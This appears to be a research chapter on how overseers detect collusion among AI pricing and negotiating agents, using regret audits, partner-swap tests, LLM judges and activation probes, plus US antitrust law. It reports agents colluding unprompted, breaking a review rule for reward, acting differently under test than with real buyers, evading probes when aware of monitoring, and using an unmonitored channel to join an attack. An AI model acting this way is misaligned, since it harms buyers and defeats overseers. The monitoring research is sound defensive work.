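An overseer often doesn't know what a seller paid, so the audit takes a range of plausible costs and uses the one that gives the seller the lowest regret. This gives the seller the benefit of the doubt, but too much of it if the range is wide. If the audit compares only the two prices above, A's regret falls to zero if its van cost 10,786 dollars, because a sale at 11,000 would then earn almost nothing. A disguised team could create such a cost on paper by selling the van from one of its businesses to another.

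Hartline and colleagues showed the problem in a simulation. Two Q-learning sellers competed for a million rounds in the two-seller market from the 2024 paper and mostly settled close to its collusive prices. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor found 0.3 plausible. The algorithm had been given the true cost, so it could pass without anyone supplying a false one. The overseer therefore needs purchase invoices and independent valuations as well as the log of offers.

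### Why the audit allows correlated offers

Two sellers can pass the audit even if their prices move together. Hartline and colleagues allow this because sellers often have the same information. For example, every hotel in a business district knows that demand is higher during the week, and charging more on those days isn't collusion. The audit only checks whether each seller uses what it knows to its own advantage.

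Later work suggests that some correlation is unavoidable. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give an example in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among three actions. In the first half of the rounds, action 1 earns 0.5 and action 2 loses 1. In the second half, action 1 loses 1 and action 2 earns 1. Action 3 always earns nothing. No single action earns more than zero overall, but an algorithm without calibrated regret has to switch soon enough to average at least 0.25 per round. It beats every fixed action because its choices track its surroundings. The paper also proves that something similar must happen in some games between two learning algorithms, if one has no calibrated regret and the other changes its behaviour gradually.

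They conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would also ban algorithms that find competitive prices. The proof relies on specially constructed games and doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. Still, it gives an overseer another reason not to treat the correlation between F and G as an offence in itself. Measuring regret can also miss harmful links. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* argues that linked offers need not leave more regret than the ordinary noise in honest offers.

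### Changing one thing at a time

An overseer can experiment on the agents to find out what an unusual pattern depends on. The overseer copies the agents, including their instructions and memory, and resumes the same situation several times, changing one thing each time. The table lists the expected results, which are predicted from how the tactics work. No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions on agents that haggle.

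| Change | Favours independence | Favours a common cause | Favours coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each agent alone | Each bargains as it did before | The agents' offers still resemble each other | The harsh agent starts making profitable concessions, or the floor disappears |
| Hide rivals' offers | Prices change only as the loss of competitive pressure would explain | The agents' offers still move together | The link between the offers disappears and prices fall |
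| Remove the message channel | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Roles or floors break down |
| Substitute an independent partner | The agent responds to the newcomer's prices as to anyone's | The agent's own conduct stays the same, but the newcomer's offers don't match it | The agent drops its role or its floor |
| Make a scripted rival undercut | The agent matches the cut if that pays, and stops when the cut ends | Agents with the same model respond alike, whoever made the cut | The agent cuts further or for longer than profit can explain |

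No row is decisive alone. An agent with a permanent harsh role, for example, will be just as harsh without its partner.

Closing a channel is also a weak test if the agents have already agreed on a plan. The overseer can instead check whether information passes between them. Test buyers tell only A the most they can pay, a figure drawn at random between 10,500 and 12,000 dollars, and all send B the same messages. If B's final offers follow the random figure, information about it must be reaching B. Neither a shared model nor market news can explain the link, because the figure is drawn independently of both. With 50 test buyers, a correlation of 0.6 would be about 4.8 standard errors from zero.

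### Replacing a partner

Substituting a stranger for an agent's usual partner looks like the most direct test of a partnership. In such tests, Q-learning algorithms turned out to have fitted their behaviour to one particular rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes 1,024 pairs that learned together and then had their strategies frozen. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they averaged 0.67. When the researchers matched each algorithm with a stranger from another pair, the average fell to 0.13. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also found that collusion broke down outside training, and that further rounds did not restore it.

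Language-model agents can keep colluding after their circumstances change. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's coding work. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were far too long for the message channel. Agents therefore had to reject the work to obey the rule, although accepting it usually earned more reward. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had done so twice, he saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models.

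Telling the agents that the reward had stopped did not reliably end the collusion. GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 56 per cent of episodes, Gemini pairs in 97 per cent and DeepSeek pairs in all of them. Cahyono then gave one agent in each pair a blank memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. In the table, the first two results columns show episodes where the reward had stopped, and the last two show episodes where it continued.

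| Model | Remaining agent's acceptances | Newcomer's acceptances | Collusion returned within five episodes, one agent replaced | Collusion returned within five episodes, both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 73% | 0% | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 runs |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 0% | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56% | 0% | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, replacing a partner ended the pair's collusion every time, because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent mostly kept breaking the rule. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference. When the reward continued, collusion often returned, even when the newcomer used a different model (69 of 90 runs).

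In a substitution test in the van market, A may therefore stay harsh after an independent seller replaces B either because it was never coordinating or because it kept a habit it formed with B. An overseer who looks only at the pair could wrongly conclude that replacing B solved the problem, because the new seller may charge an ordinary price while A behaves exactly as before. The test also has to run long enough, since none of Cahyono's pairs colluded in the first episode after a replacement.

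Wiping memories helps to separate these cases. Suppose A's final offer averages 13,800 dollars beside B and 13,750 beside a newcomer, but 11,900 once A's memory is blank. The higher offers then come from A's past, and the overseer can search A's record for B's part in them. If A still offers 13,800 after the wipe, the cause is its instructions or its model. A partial wipe may not be enough. After the reward stopped, deleting past messages ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents, reduced it to 45 per cent of episodes for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. Closing a channel may fail to break up an agreement for the same reason.

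Checking code is very different from haggling, and Cahyono's attempts to repeat the experiment in two markets failed because new agents didn't compete there to begin with. He therefore couldn't tell a persistent agreement from the agents' ordinary behaviour. An overseer should first confirm that fresh copies of A and B compete. The substitute should also be a similar kind of agent to the one it replaces, because otherwise a change may come from the newcomer's type, as with the mixed pairs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

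### Provoking a response to a price cut

Since Calvano and colleagues' experiment, economists have forced one seller to cut its price to see whether others punish it. In the van market, C might be scripted to ask 11,000 dollars for one week and then return to 11,700. B could match the cut and go back up with C, as many competitors would. If B instead asks 10,000 for the next three weeks, it earns 1,000 a week when it could earn 2,600 by asking 11,600. Ordinary competition doesn't explain giving up that profit, although a bad pricing rule might.

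The overseer should also try forcing a price rise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that the rival's price fell after a forced cut in 1,013 of the 1,024 Q-learning pairs, but also after a forced rise to the monopoly price in 960 of them. In 914 pairs, prices would have returned to the same pattern from any starting point. Most of the recoveries that looked like forgiveness after a punishment would therefore have followed any disturbance. But a real punishment strategy may also react to any departure from the agreed price, so a fall in the rival's price after a forced rise doesn't rule one out.

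A better test is whether the response makes cutting unprofitable. The same study confirmed that undercutting for a single period lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best strategy against each frozen rival earned 17.5 per cent more on average than keeping to the high price. The responses deterred that particular cut but left more profitable ones available, which the algorithms had never found. An overseer can't calculate the best strategy against a language model exactly, but can try scripted cuts of different sizes and lengths and see whether any is profitable.

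### Mapping responses and checking settings

An overseer with access to the agents could also record what they would do in every situation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) does this for pricing algorithms that have stopped learning. Each point on its graph is a combination of last period's prices, with an arrow to the prices the algorithms would set next.

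With two sellers and three prices, there are nine points, one for each pair of prices. In a simple competitive market, all nine lead straight to the low price. In one collusive pattern, the collusive price leads back to itself, but seven of the other points lead first to the low price for both sellers and then to the collusive price. That low-price point is a bottleneck, as a punishment would be. Eschenbaum and Meylahn count how many points reach the final price through the busiest point on the way, including that point itself. The count is one in the competitive example and eight in the collusive one. They also count the points that lead directly to the final price, including the final price itself, and find nine in the competitive example and two in the collusive one.

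In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms with 15 prices, the profit index had a correlation of +0.67 with the bottleneck measure and −0.67 with the count of direct routes. The method needs no information about costs or demand. But Eschenbaum and Meylahn call it a screen and give no threshold for collusion. It doesn't show whether the final price is high, and it misses sellers that punish a price cut by competing forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive relied on this punishment. The correlation with profit also doesn't show that the bottleneck deters anyone.

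The main obstacle in haggling is the number of possible situations. Three sellers with 15 possible prices and a memory of two rounds give 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, situations before counting any conversation. Language models can also answer the same message differently each time. An overseer could still test A's agent in a few unobserved situations, such as a buyer who walks away or a partner who has already sold its van.

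Another test looks at the settings the agents' designers chose. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) had two Q-learning sellers compete under a million combinations of settings for learning speed, experimentation and patience. Each designer's choice was the best reply to the other's in only one combination, which produced erratic prices slightly above the competitive level. The most collusive results required settings that at least one designer could have improved on by changing only their own. Carissimo and colleagues regard choosing such settings as explicit collusion between the designers.

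The proposed three-step test rejects the idea that the designers chose their settings competitively if prices hardly vary, the two sellers' price patterns differ, or average prices are far above the bottom of the range.

This is too much to infer from a failure to choose the best settings, since dealers may keep a vendor's defaults, copy each other or make mistakes. The result also depends on counting profits earned during learning, when experiments cost money, whereas Calvano and colleagues looked at what happened after learning. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that their market is unlikely to exist in reality. Applied to vans, their three steps would reject most honest dealers, whose prices are often steady and differ from dealer to dealer.

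The underlying comparison is still useful. The overseer can keep B's and C's agents as they are, give A's agent several reasonable sets of instructions, and see whether A's dealer could easily have earned more. But dealers can pass this test while tacitly coordinating. Suppose B's and C's dealers each tell their agent to ask for $11,700, and to sell at cost permanently if the other agent undercuts it. Undercutting would earn at most $2,699 once and almost nothing afterwards, while keeping to the price earns $1,350 every week. If both dealers are patient, neither could do better with other instructions, so both would pass this test but fail the regret audit.

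### Whether test results hold in the market

Hartline and colleagues prefer logs from the live market to laboratory tests because an overseer can try only a tiny share of the situations an agent may meet. A seller can also hide its conduct from a test, and they cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. A dealer could similarly instruct A to make concessions to buyers with new accounts, and a language model may detect that a scripted buyer doesn't write like a person.

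A test can also fail to reproduce existing coordination. The Q-learning pairs lost most of their coordination when matched with new partners, and an agent may need weeks of shared history before it behaves as it does in the market. The regret audit, which relies on logs, covers only what the agent did during the audited period. A dealer who tossed a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm would pass the audit if the coin selected the competitive one.

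The overseer can check how well test results predict an agent's behaviour with real buyers. Copies should have the live agents' memory as well as their settings, and test buyers can reuse messages from past negotiations. A marketplace can also make some changes, such as hiding rivals' offers, for a random share of real buyers, then compare how the agent treats test buyers and real ones. Suppose agent A lowers its price by an average of 900 dollars for 100 test buyers and 250 dollars for 100 similar real buyers, with a standard deviation of 500 dollars in both groups. The 650-dollar gap is about nine standard errors, so A's good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves in the market. The overseer should find out how A told the two groups apart.

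## Reading agents' messages and internal activations

Screens and experiments use the offers that agents make. An overseer with more access can also read the messages agents send one another, the reasoning they write before acting, and their activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally to produce each word. A marketplace that hosts the agents may have the messages and the reasoning, but usually only the company that runs the model can record the activations.

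The overseer first has to find out where the agents talk, because a log of the official channels won't contain messages sent elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI found an unmonitored message board during a test meant to be isolated and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

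### What counts as evidence of a shared plan

Suppose that before either agent answered the buyer, A proposed to B that A would stay near $14,000 while B closed at $11,700, and B agreed. This would be strong evidence of coordination because the later offers matched the proposal, B had accepted it, and keeping to the plan would hurt A unless someone else gained. If A had only told B its own price, a competition authority might still take an interest, but the message would not show a joint plan.

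An agent's written reasoning shows only that agent's intentions, at best. Even if B's notes mention keeping prices stable, C may not share that aim. The notes may also be wrong about the market, as were those of Lee's Gemini agents, which set prices too high. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that monitoring a model's written reasoning is fragile once training puts pressure on that reasoning.

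Rose and colleagues first define collusion to require that the agent would not have taken the harmful action without some earlier message. They then drop this causal requirement because an observer can't always rerun the agents. An overseer who has copies of A and B can test for causation by resuming both agents from the moment after the message, 50 times with it and 50 times with it deleted. If A holds at $13,800 in 45 of the runs with the message and 8 without it, the message changed what A did.

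### Setting up a language-model judge

A busy marketplace produces more messages than people can read, so researchers often have another language model, called a judge, score them first. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a judge answer three questions about each transcript on a scale from 0 to 5. On the first question, whether the agents colluded, a 2 meant mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and a 4 meant strong collusion.

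To check the judge, three people scored the same 36 transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. The table gives agreement among the three as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The other two columns use Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. For each comparison, two of the three people served as the reference, and the researchers compared both the judge and the third person with them.

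| Question to the judge | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge against two people (tau) | Third person against two people (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents collude? | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did they try to tamper with others' decisions elsewhere? | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Did they plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge did about as well as a person, which is fair for the first question. On the second, the judge did clearly worse, although with so few transcripts the difference could be due to chance. On the third, people agreed with one another only moderately, so their ratings were not a firm standard for assessing the judge. The sample also contained equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-scoring transcripts, which probably makes agreement higher than it would be on ordinary messages.

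An overseer cannot set the threshold from agreement about order alone, because a judge that scored every transcript one point too high would have almost the same tau. Scores also depend on the judge model. When Nakamura and colleagues used the small GPT-5.4-nano, it gave lower scores and found less collusion. As with a screen, the overseer has to measure the judge's false-positive rate on independent agents.

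Answers to narrower questions are easier to check. In a separate experiment, the same researchers told a monitor to flag agents that privately agreed which tasks to claim, avoid or leave for one another, and to cite the exact messages behind each flag. They told it to ignore agents that only stated a preference. For agents selling vans, the monitor could look for agreements about who holds out, who closes the sale, what minimum price to accept or who takes which buyer. It should not see the offers, because a suspicious price could make it misread an innocent message.

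### Talk without action, and action without talk

Agents can agree on a plan and then fail to carry it out. They can also gain together without writing anything that a judge recognises as collusion. *Colosseum* measures both by giving agents three tasks with a known best result. In the first, six agents divide up software work, each with its own skills and costs. In the second, hospital departments schedule patients while another agent distributes supplies. In the third, agents arrange meetings. The agents discuss the task before choosing their actions. Every agent in a run uses the same model.

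Each agent earns a reward for its choice, and the system as a whole should maximise the total. An agent's regret is the most it could have added to its own reward by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Unlike calibrated regret, this covers a single decision. For a coalition, meaning the agents suspected of working together,

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

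If the coalition's members could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently and the others could each have gained 4, the coalition advantage is 3.

To look for collusion without instructions, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in the software task. The instructions didn't mention collusion or suggest a use for the channel. The researchers compared these runs with runs that had no private channel and sorted six models into three forms of collusion:

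| Form | Judge's score with the private channel | Coalition advantage with the private channel | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Higher | Higher | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| Attempted | Higher | Little or no gain | Kimi-K2-Instruct, Kimi-K2-Thinking |
| Hidden | Little or no rise | Higher | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini |

With GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the coalition advantage was 18.5 per cent above the baseline although the judge saw minimal collusion.

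These labels rest on only ten runs per model in each condition, and a revised version of the study, with 19 models, shows how uncertain they are. In these tasks, uninstructed collusion appeared mostly in what the agents said rather than in what they gained. On average, the private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31 points, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. Models whose talk became more collusive did not tend to gain more either. The correlation between the two changes was −0.24, which could easily be due to chance.

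GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 runs, the channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30) but the judge's score by only 0.13. The researchers added runs for this model because its first ten showed a large gain, so the estimate is probably too high.

Agents may talk about coordinating but fail to do it because they lack the skill. Two Kimi agents instructed to favour their coalition missed better choices that were still available, even when they moved first. Telling them to deceive the others gave them less of an advantage than telling them to maximise their joint reward. Success also depends on the agents' roles. In the hospital task, instructed coalitions reliably reached their goals if they included the agent that controlled supplies, but often failed without it.

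Actions that suggest collusion are harder to interpret when the agents' messages don't discuss it. Two agents that can exchange information privately may make better choices, which increases their advantage even if they have no plan against the others.

Coalition advantage would also be misleading when one agent plays a harsh role and the other a mild one. If A gives up 500 dollars per buyer and B gives up nothing, the pair's average regret is 250 dollars. If independent sellers average 100 dollars, the coalition advantage is −150 dollars, and the team appears to be losing. As with calibrated regret, the overseer also has to look at the pair's joint profit.

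For each pair of agents, the overseer should keep one record of what they propose in messages and another of the offers they make. Different people or judges should score each record. If A and B agree on a price floor of $11,700 but keep selling for $10,500, the overseer has evidence that they tried to coordinate but no evidence of harm. A single combined suspicion score would hide this difference.

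Reading private messages can also change what agents achieve if someone acts on the findings. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, a monitor that posted its findings where every agent could see them reduced the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 points.

### Probes trained on colluding agents

Monitors that read full conversations can still miss coordination: in one task that Rose and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. Activations offer another place to look. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers record activations from agents known to be colluding and agents known to be honest, then find the direction d that best separates them. A new agent with activations z gets the score

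s = z · d

A higher score means that the agent's activations look more like a colluder's.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on a committee task in which four agents discuss two options and vote. In the collusion runs, two of the agents first use a private channel to plan how to steer the vote towards the worse option. In the control runs, all four are honest. The researchers ran 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, once in each condition. They then trained the probe on 16 fields and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each field.

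An overseer usually wants to know whether anyone in a group is colluding, which requires combining the agents' scores. Rose and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Peak suspicion** takes the highest score.
- **Deception split** subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- **The asymmetry probe** feeds the scores' average, range, variance and deception split into a second classifier.
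- **Sorted concatenation** puts the agents in order of their scores and gives their activations to a second classifier.
- **Activation alignment** measures how similar the activations are, averaged over every pair of agents.

Suppose four sellers score 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Peak suspicion, the highest score, is 2.1. The deception split, the average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two, is 1.7. If the sellers score 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 instead, peak suspicion is still 2.1, but the split falls to 0.2. The second set of scores may be high only because the probe was trained on committees and haggling raises every agent's score. The split avoids mistaking this for collusion, but calculating it this way assumes that exactly two of the four sellers collude. No method was best on every task and model.

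The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a random collusion run scores higher than a random control run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the committee task, accuracy was 1.00 for all four models tested. On a card game in which two players secretly worked together, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00 without further training. Accuracy averaged only 0.73 when Molinari and Bettineschi ran the probes with four models on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation.

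An overseer also needs few false alarms. On the harder tasks, the best method caught only 38 per cent of colluding runs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 10 out of 1,000 groups of sellers collude, such a probe would flag about 4 of them and about 10 honest groups. The 1 per cent rate is also uncertain, because these tasks had only 36 control runs. A method with no false alarms in 36 runs could still raise false alarms in up to about 8 per cent of honest runs.

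Combining evidence from many conversations could help an overseer detect collusion. Rose and colleagues have proposed a rule for doing this but have not yet tested it. The rule turns each observation into a number that averages at most 1 when nobody is colluding, whatever happened before. The overseer multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5 per cent, however often the overseer checks. For example, four conversations that gave 2, 3, 0.8 and 5 would trigger the alarm, since their product is 24.

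### Colluders without instructions

None of these tasks involved bargaining with a person, and the colluders in the committee task and the card game had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues therefore also tried the probes on pairs of agents that checked each other's work, much as in Cahyono's experiment. Nobody told these agents to collude, but at least one of them did in 229 of 480 rounds. Another language model detected the agents putting the coordination into words in only 2 of those rounds. It isn't clear whether the agents in the other 227 were colluding deliberately or judging badly.

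The probes did poorly here. Sorted concatenation reached an accuracy of 0.73 and activation alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than guessing. So a low score from a probe trained on instructed colluders is weak evidence that agents haven't started coordinating without being told to.

Probes also need access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release these for their main commercial models. Whoever records the activations must run the model on everything the agent has read, including its dealer's instructions. If the dealer told A to hold out so that B can close, reading the instructions is simpler and more convincing than using any probe. A probe is most useful when neither the instructions nor the messages show coordination, but the results so far are weakest in those cases. A probe could still help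 if a vendor agrees to share the probe's scores but not its customers' instructions.

According to Rose and colleagues, Das and others found that when agents knew about the monitoring, probes still ranked them fairly well, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

### Concepts that only two agents share

Molinari and Bettineschi looked for collusion without training on examples of it. They used the Jacobian lens, a method published in 2026 that translates activations in a model's middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce, whether or not it writes them. The researchers call the space of these words the J-space.

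The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash play all the agents in the committee task and read each colluder's internal activations just before it replied. In 86 of 100 cases, the ten strongest words in at least one middle layer included a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. When the same agents had honest instructions, such a word appeared in 33 of 100 cases. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the two colluders shared one of these words that neither of the other agents had. In the control runs, some pair of agents shared a word in this way in 4 of 50.

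The gap would probably be smaller in new runs, because the researchers built their word lists from words common in these same colluders' activations. The colluders also had instructions to conceal their coordination, so some of the words may come only from those instructions.

The card game provides stronger evidence that agents act on such concepts. One agent had to judge whether the remaining cards were favourable. When the researchers swapped two concepts in its activations, it judged 57 per cent of unfavourable hands to be favourable, up from 2 per cent. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

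Their detector, J-PACT, uses no word list. It calculates how large a share each concept has in an agent's activations, then compares what two agents share with what they share with everyone else. For agents i and j and a concept c,

sharing = √(i's share of c × j's share of c)

pair contrast = sharing between i and j − average sharing between either of them and the other agents

The detector sets negative contrasts to zero. If "minimum" has a share of 0.04 in A, 0.09 in B, and 0.01 in both C and D, then A and B's sharing is 0.06. A's sharing with each outsider is 0.02 and B's is 0.03. These average 0.025, and subtracting that from 0.06 gives a pair contrast of 0.035. If the buyer had asked all four agents about their minimum price, the concept would be strong in all of them and the contrast would be close to zero.

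J-PACT averages the contrast over concepts, layers and rounds, and scores each run by its most suspicious pair. The table compares J-PACT's accuracy with the trained probes' accuracy, averaged over four models.

| Task | Trained probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Card game | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Six harder kinds of task | 0.729 | 0.519 |

On the committee task, J-PACT's accuracy rose from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 0.92 after three. When it flagged a run, it correctly separated the colluding pair from the honest pair 99 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. With four agents, it cannot identify which pair is colluding, so the overseer has to examine both.

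J-PACT assumes that all the agents run on the same model and that honest agents have the same role. It did no better than guessing on the harder tasks, which gave agents different roles. Van sellers may use different models, and their dealers may give them different negotiating styles. Two honest agents both told to be firm could share concepts that the others lack. J-PACT may therefore be more useful for agents from one vendor that share a template than for a mixed market.

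### What each level of access adds

The table assumes that the overseer has a complete and authentic record at each level. Its entries on bargaining are inferred from experiments on other tasks.

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | Patterns that independent sellers rarely produce; what buyers paid | Whether a plan, a common cause or ordinary competition produced the pattern |
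| Messages | An agreement on roles, floors or buyers; who proposed it and when | Whether the agents kept to it; plans made outside the logged channels or never put into plain words |
| Written reasoning | The reasons an agent gave for an offer; whether it mentioned a partner | Whether those reasons produced the offer; whether the partner had the same aim |
| Activations | Whether an agent resembles known colluders; which concepts two agents share with nobody else | What the agents agreed; whether it changed an offer or harmed the buyer; reliably, coordination unlike the training examples |

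## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

An overseer who has screened the offers, tested the agents and read their messages may have conflicting results. To combine them, the overseer needs the base rate (the share of pairs that coordinate), the share of coordinating pairs that each test catches, and each test's false-positive rate.

### Combining two tests

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 pairs of agents, and 2 per cent of them, or 200 pairs, coordinate. A screen that catches 90 per cent of coordinating pairs marks 180 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, it also marks 490 of the 9,800 independent pairs. Only 180 of the 670 marked pairs coordinate, so a marked pair has a 27 per cent chance of coordinating.

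The overseer then gives the 670 marked pairs another test, which catches 80 per cent of coordinating pairs and wrongly marks 5 per cent of independent ones. It marks 144 of the coordinating pairs and about 25 of the others, so a pair that fails both tests has an 85 per cent chance of coordinating. The same calculation in odds is

odds after both tests = (2 / 98) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.05) = 5.9

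or about 5.9 to 1. The screen multiplies the odds by 18 and the other test multiplies them by 16, whatever the odds were at the start. The final probability therefore depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of pairs that coordinate | Chance after failing the screen | Chance after failing both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 37% |
| 2% | 27% | 85% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Nobody knows the base rate of coordination among agents that haggle, and it depends on which kind of coordination the overseer is looking for. In Lee's posted-price markets, 45 per cent of runs reached near-monopoly profits without any instruction to coordinate, so tacit coordination may be common among some models. Secret agreements between dealers could be far rarer. An overseer should report the result for several base rates instead of choosing one.

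Passing a screen is evidence against a tactic only if the screen could have caught that tactic. In this example, a pair that passes has a 0.2 per cent chance of coordinating. But a screen for prices that stay close together may flag a team with fixed harsh and mild roles no more often than it flags an independent pair, in which case a pass is not evidence against that tactic.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

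The 85 per cent figure assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose the screen marks pairs whose offers rise and fall together, and the other test compares the agents' written reasoning. Two agents with the same base model and vendor template may look alike on both tests, even if their dealers have never met.

If 245 of the 490 wrongly marked pairs share a model and a template, and the comparison of reasoning marks 80 per cent of these, it marks 196 of them, plus about 12 of the other 245. Adding the 144 coordinating pairs gives 352 pairs that fail both tests, of which only 41 per cent coordinate. The comparison of reasoning could still have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent across all 9,800 independent pairs, so the published rate would not reveal the problem.

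The overseer needs the other test's false-positive rate among independent pairs that the screen has already marked. One way to measure it is to run copies of agents in isolation, keep the pairs that fail the screen, and give those pairs the other test. If 25 of 60 fail that test, the rate to use is 42 per cent, not 5. Similarly, the test's 80 per cent catch rate has to hold among the teams that the screen caught.

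A test that the shared model cannot affect in the same way is even better, such as the one in which test buyers tell only A a randomly drawn limit. If B's offers matched that limit, they would strengthen the evidence from a suspicious screen result much more than a second measure of similarity would.

### What each mistake costs

How sure an overseer has to be depends on what they plan to do. If acting against an independent pair costs F, and leaving a coordinating pair alone costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of coordination exceeds

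F / (F + M)

Suppose a coordinating pair costs buyers 300 dollars on each of 50 sales before the next review, or 15,000 dollars in all. Asking two honest dealers for their ownership records might cost them 500 dollars, so the request is justified if the chance of coordination is above about 3 per cent. Suspending their agents might cost them 60,000 dollars in lost sales, so suspension is justified only above 80 per cent. If the chance is 27 per cent, or even 41 per cent, the dealers should have to show their records but their agents should be allowed to keep trading. At 85 per cent, suspension is narrowly justified.

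The formula assumes that the response ends the harm. It also leaves out some losses that are hard to measure in money, such as damage to a dealer's reputation and the competition that buyers lose when two honest sellers disappear. Even so, it shows why the threshold should depend on the response. A screen that leads only to a request for documents can have a low threshold, while a penalty needs much stronger evidence.

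### What American law requires

Some coordination is lawful, so if there is an 85 per cent chance that two agents coordinate, the chance of an offence is lower. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, a conspiracy requires an agreement. Rulings in 1939 and 1946 found firms liable without an explicit agreement, but later decisions have required one, according to Hartline and colleagues. Courts can infer an agreement from parallel conduct plus other evidence that tends to rule out independent action.

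Among van sellers, the parallel conduct might be final offers that cluster at $11,700. The additional evidence might be that A gives up profitable sales only when B is there to make them instead, or that B's offers track a figure known only to A. Courts do not appear to have ruled on tests like these. The case would be easier if two dealers' agents had agreed on a price floor in messages. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) think existing law could readily deal with two firms' chatbots that emailed each other about carrying out an agreement to raise prices.

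The leading case on shared pricing software concerns rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used landlords' confidential data to align their prices. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the settlement:

- RealPage may not use one owner's nonpublic data when its software recommends rents for another owner's property, apart from a narrow exception for new properties.
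- It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Any limit on how fast recommended rents can fall must match the limit on how fast they can rise.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations, and a court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

RealPage paid no damages under this settlement and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A judge approved it in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. In October 2026, another federal court approved separate settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some states are still pursuing their own claims. Because these cases were settled, it is unknown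 how a court would have ruled on the software.

The RealPage judgment doesn't bind van dealers, but its definitions are a useful guide to which information is sensitive. It treats an asking price as public if a landlord gives it to anyone who reasonably appears to be a prospective renter. It treats a landlord's pricing strategy and software settings as confidential unless they are readily accessible to the public. By analogy, it is much more serious for a vendor to tell C's agent B's reservation price than to tell it what B quoted to a buyer.

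### State rules on shared algorithms

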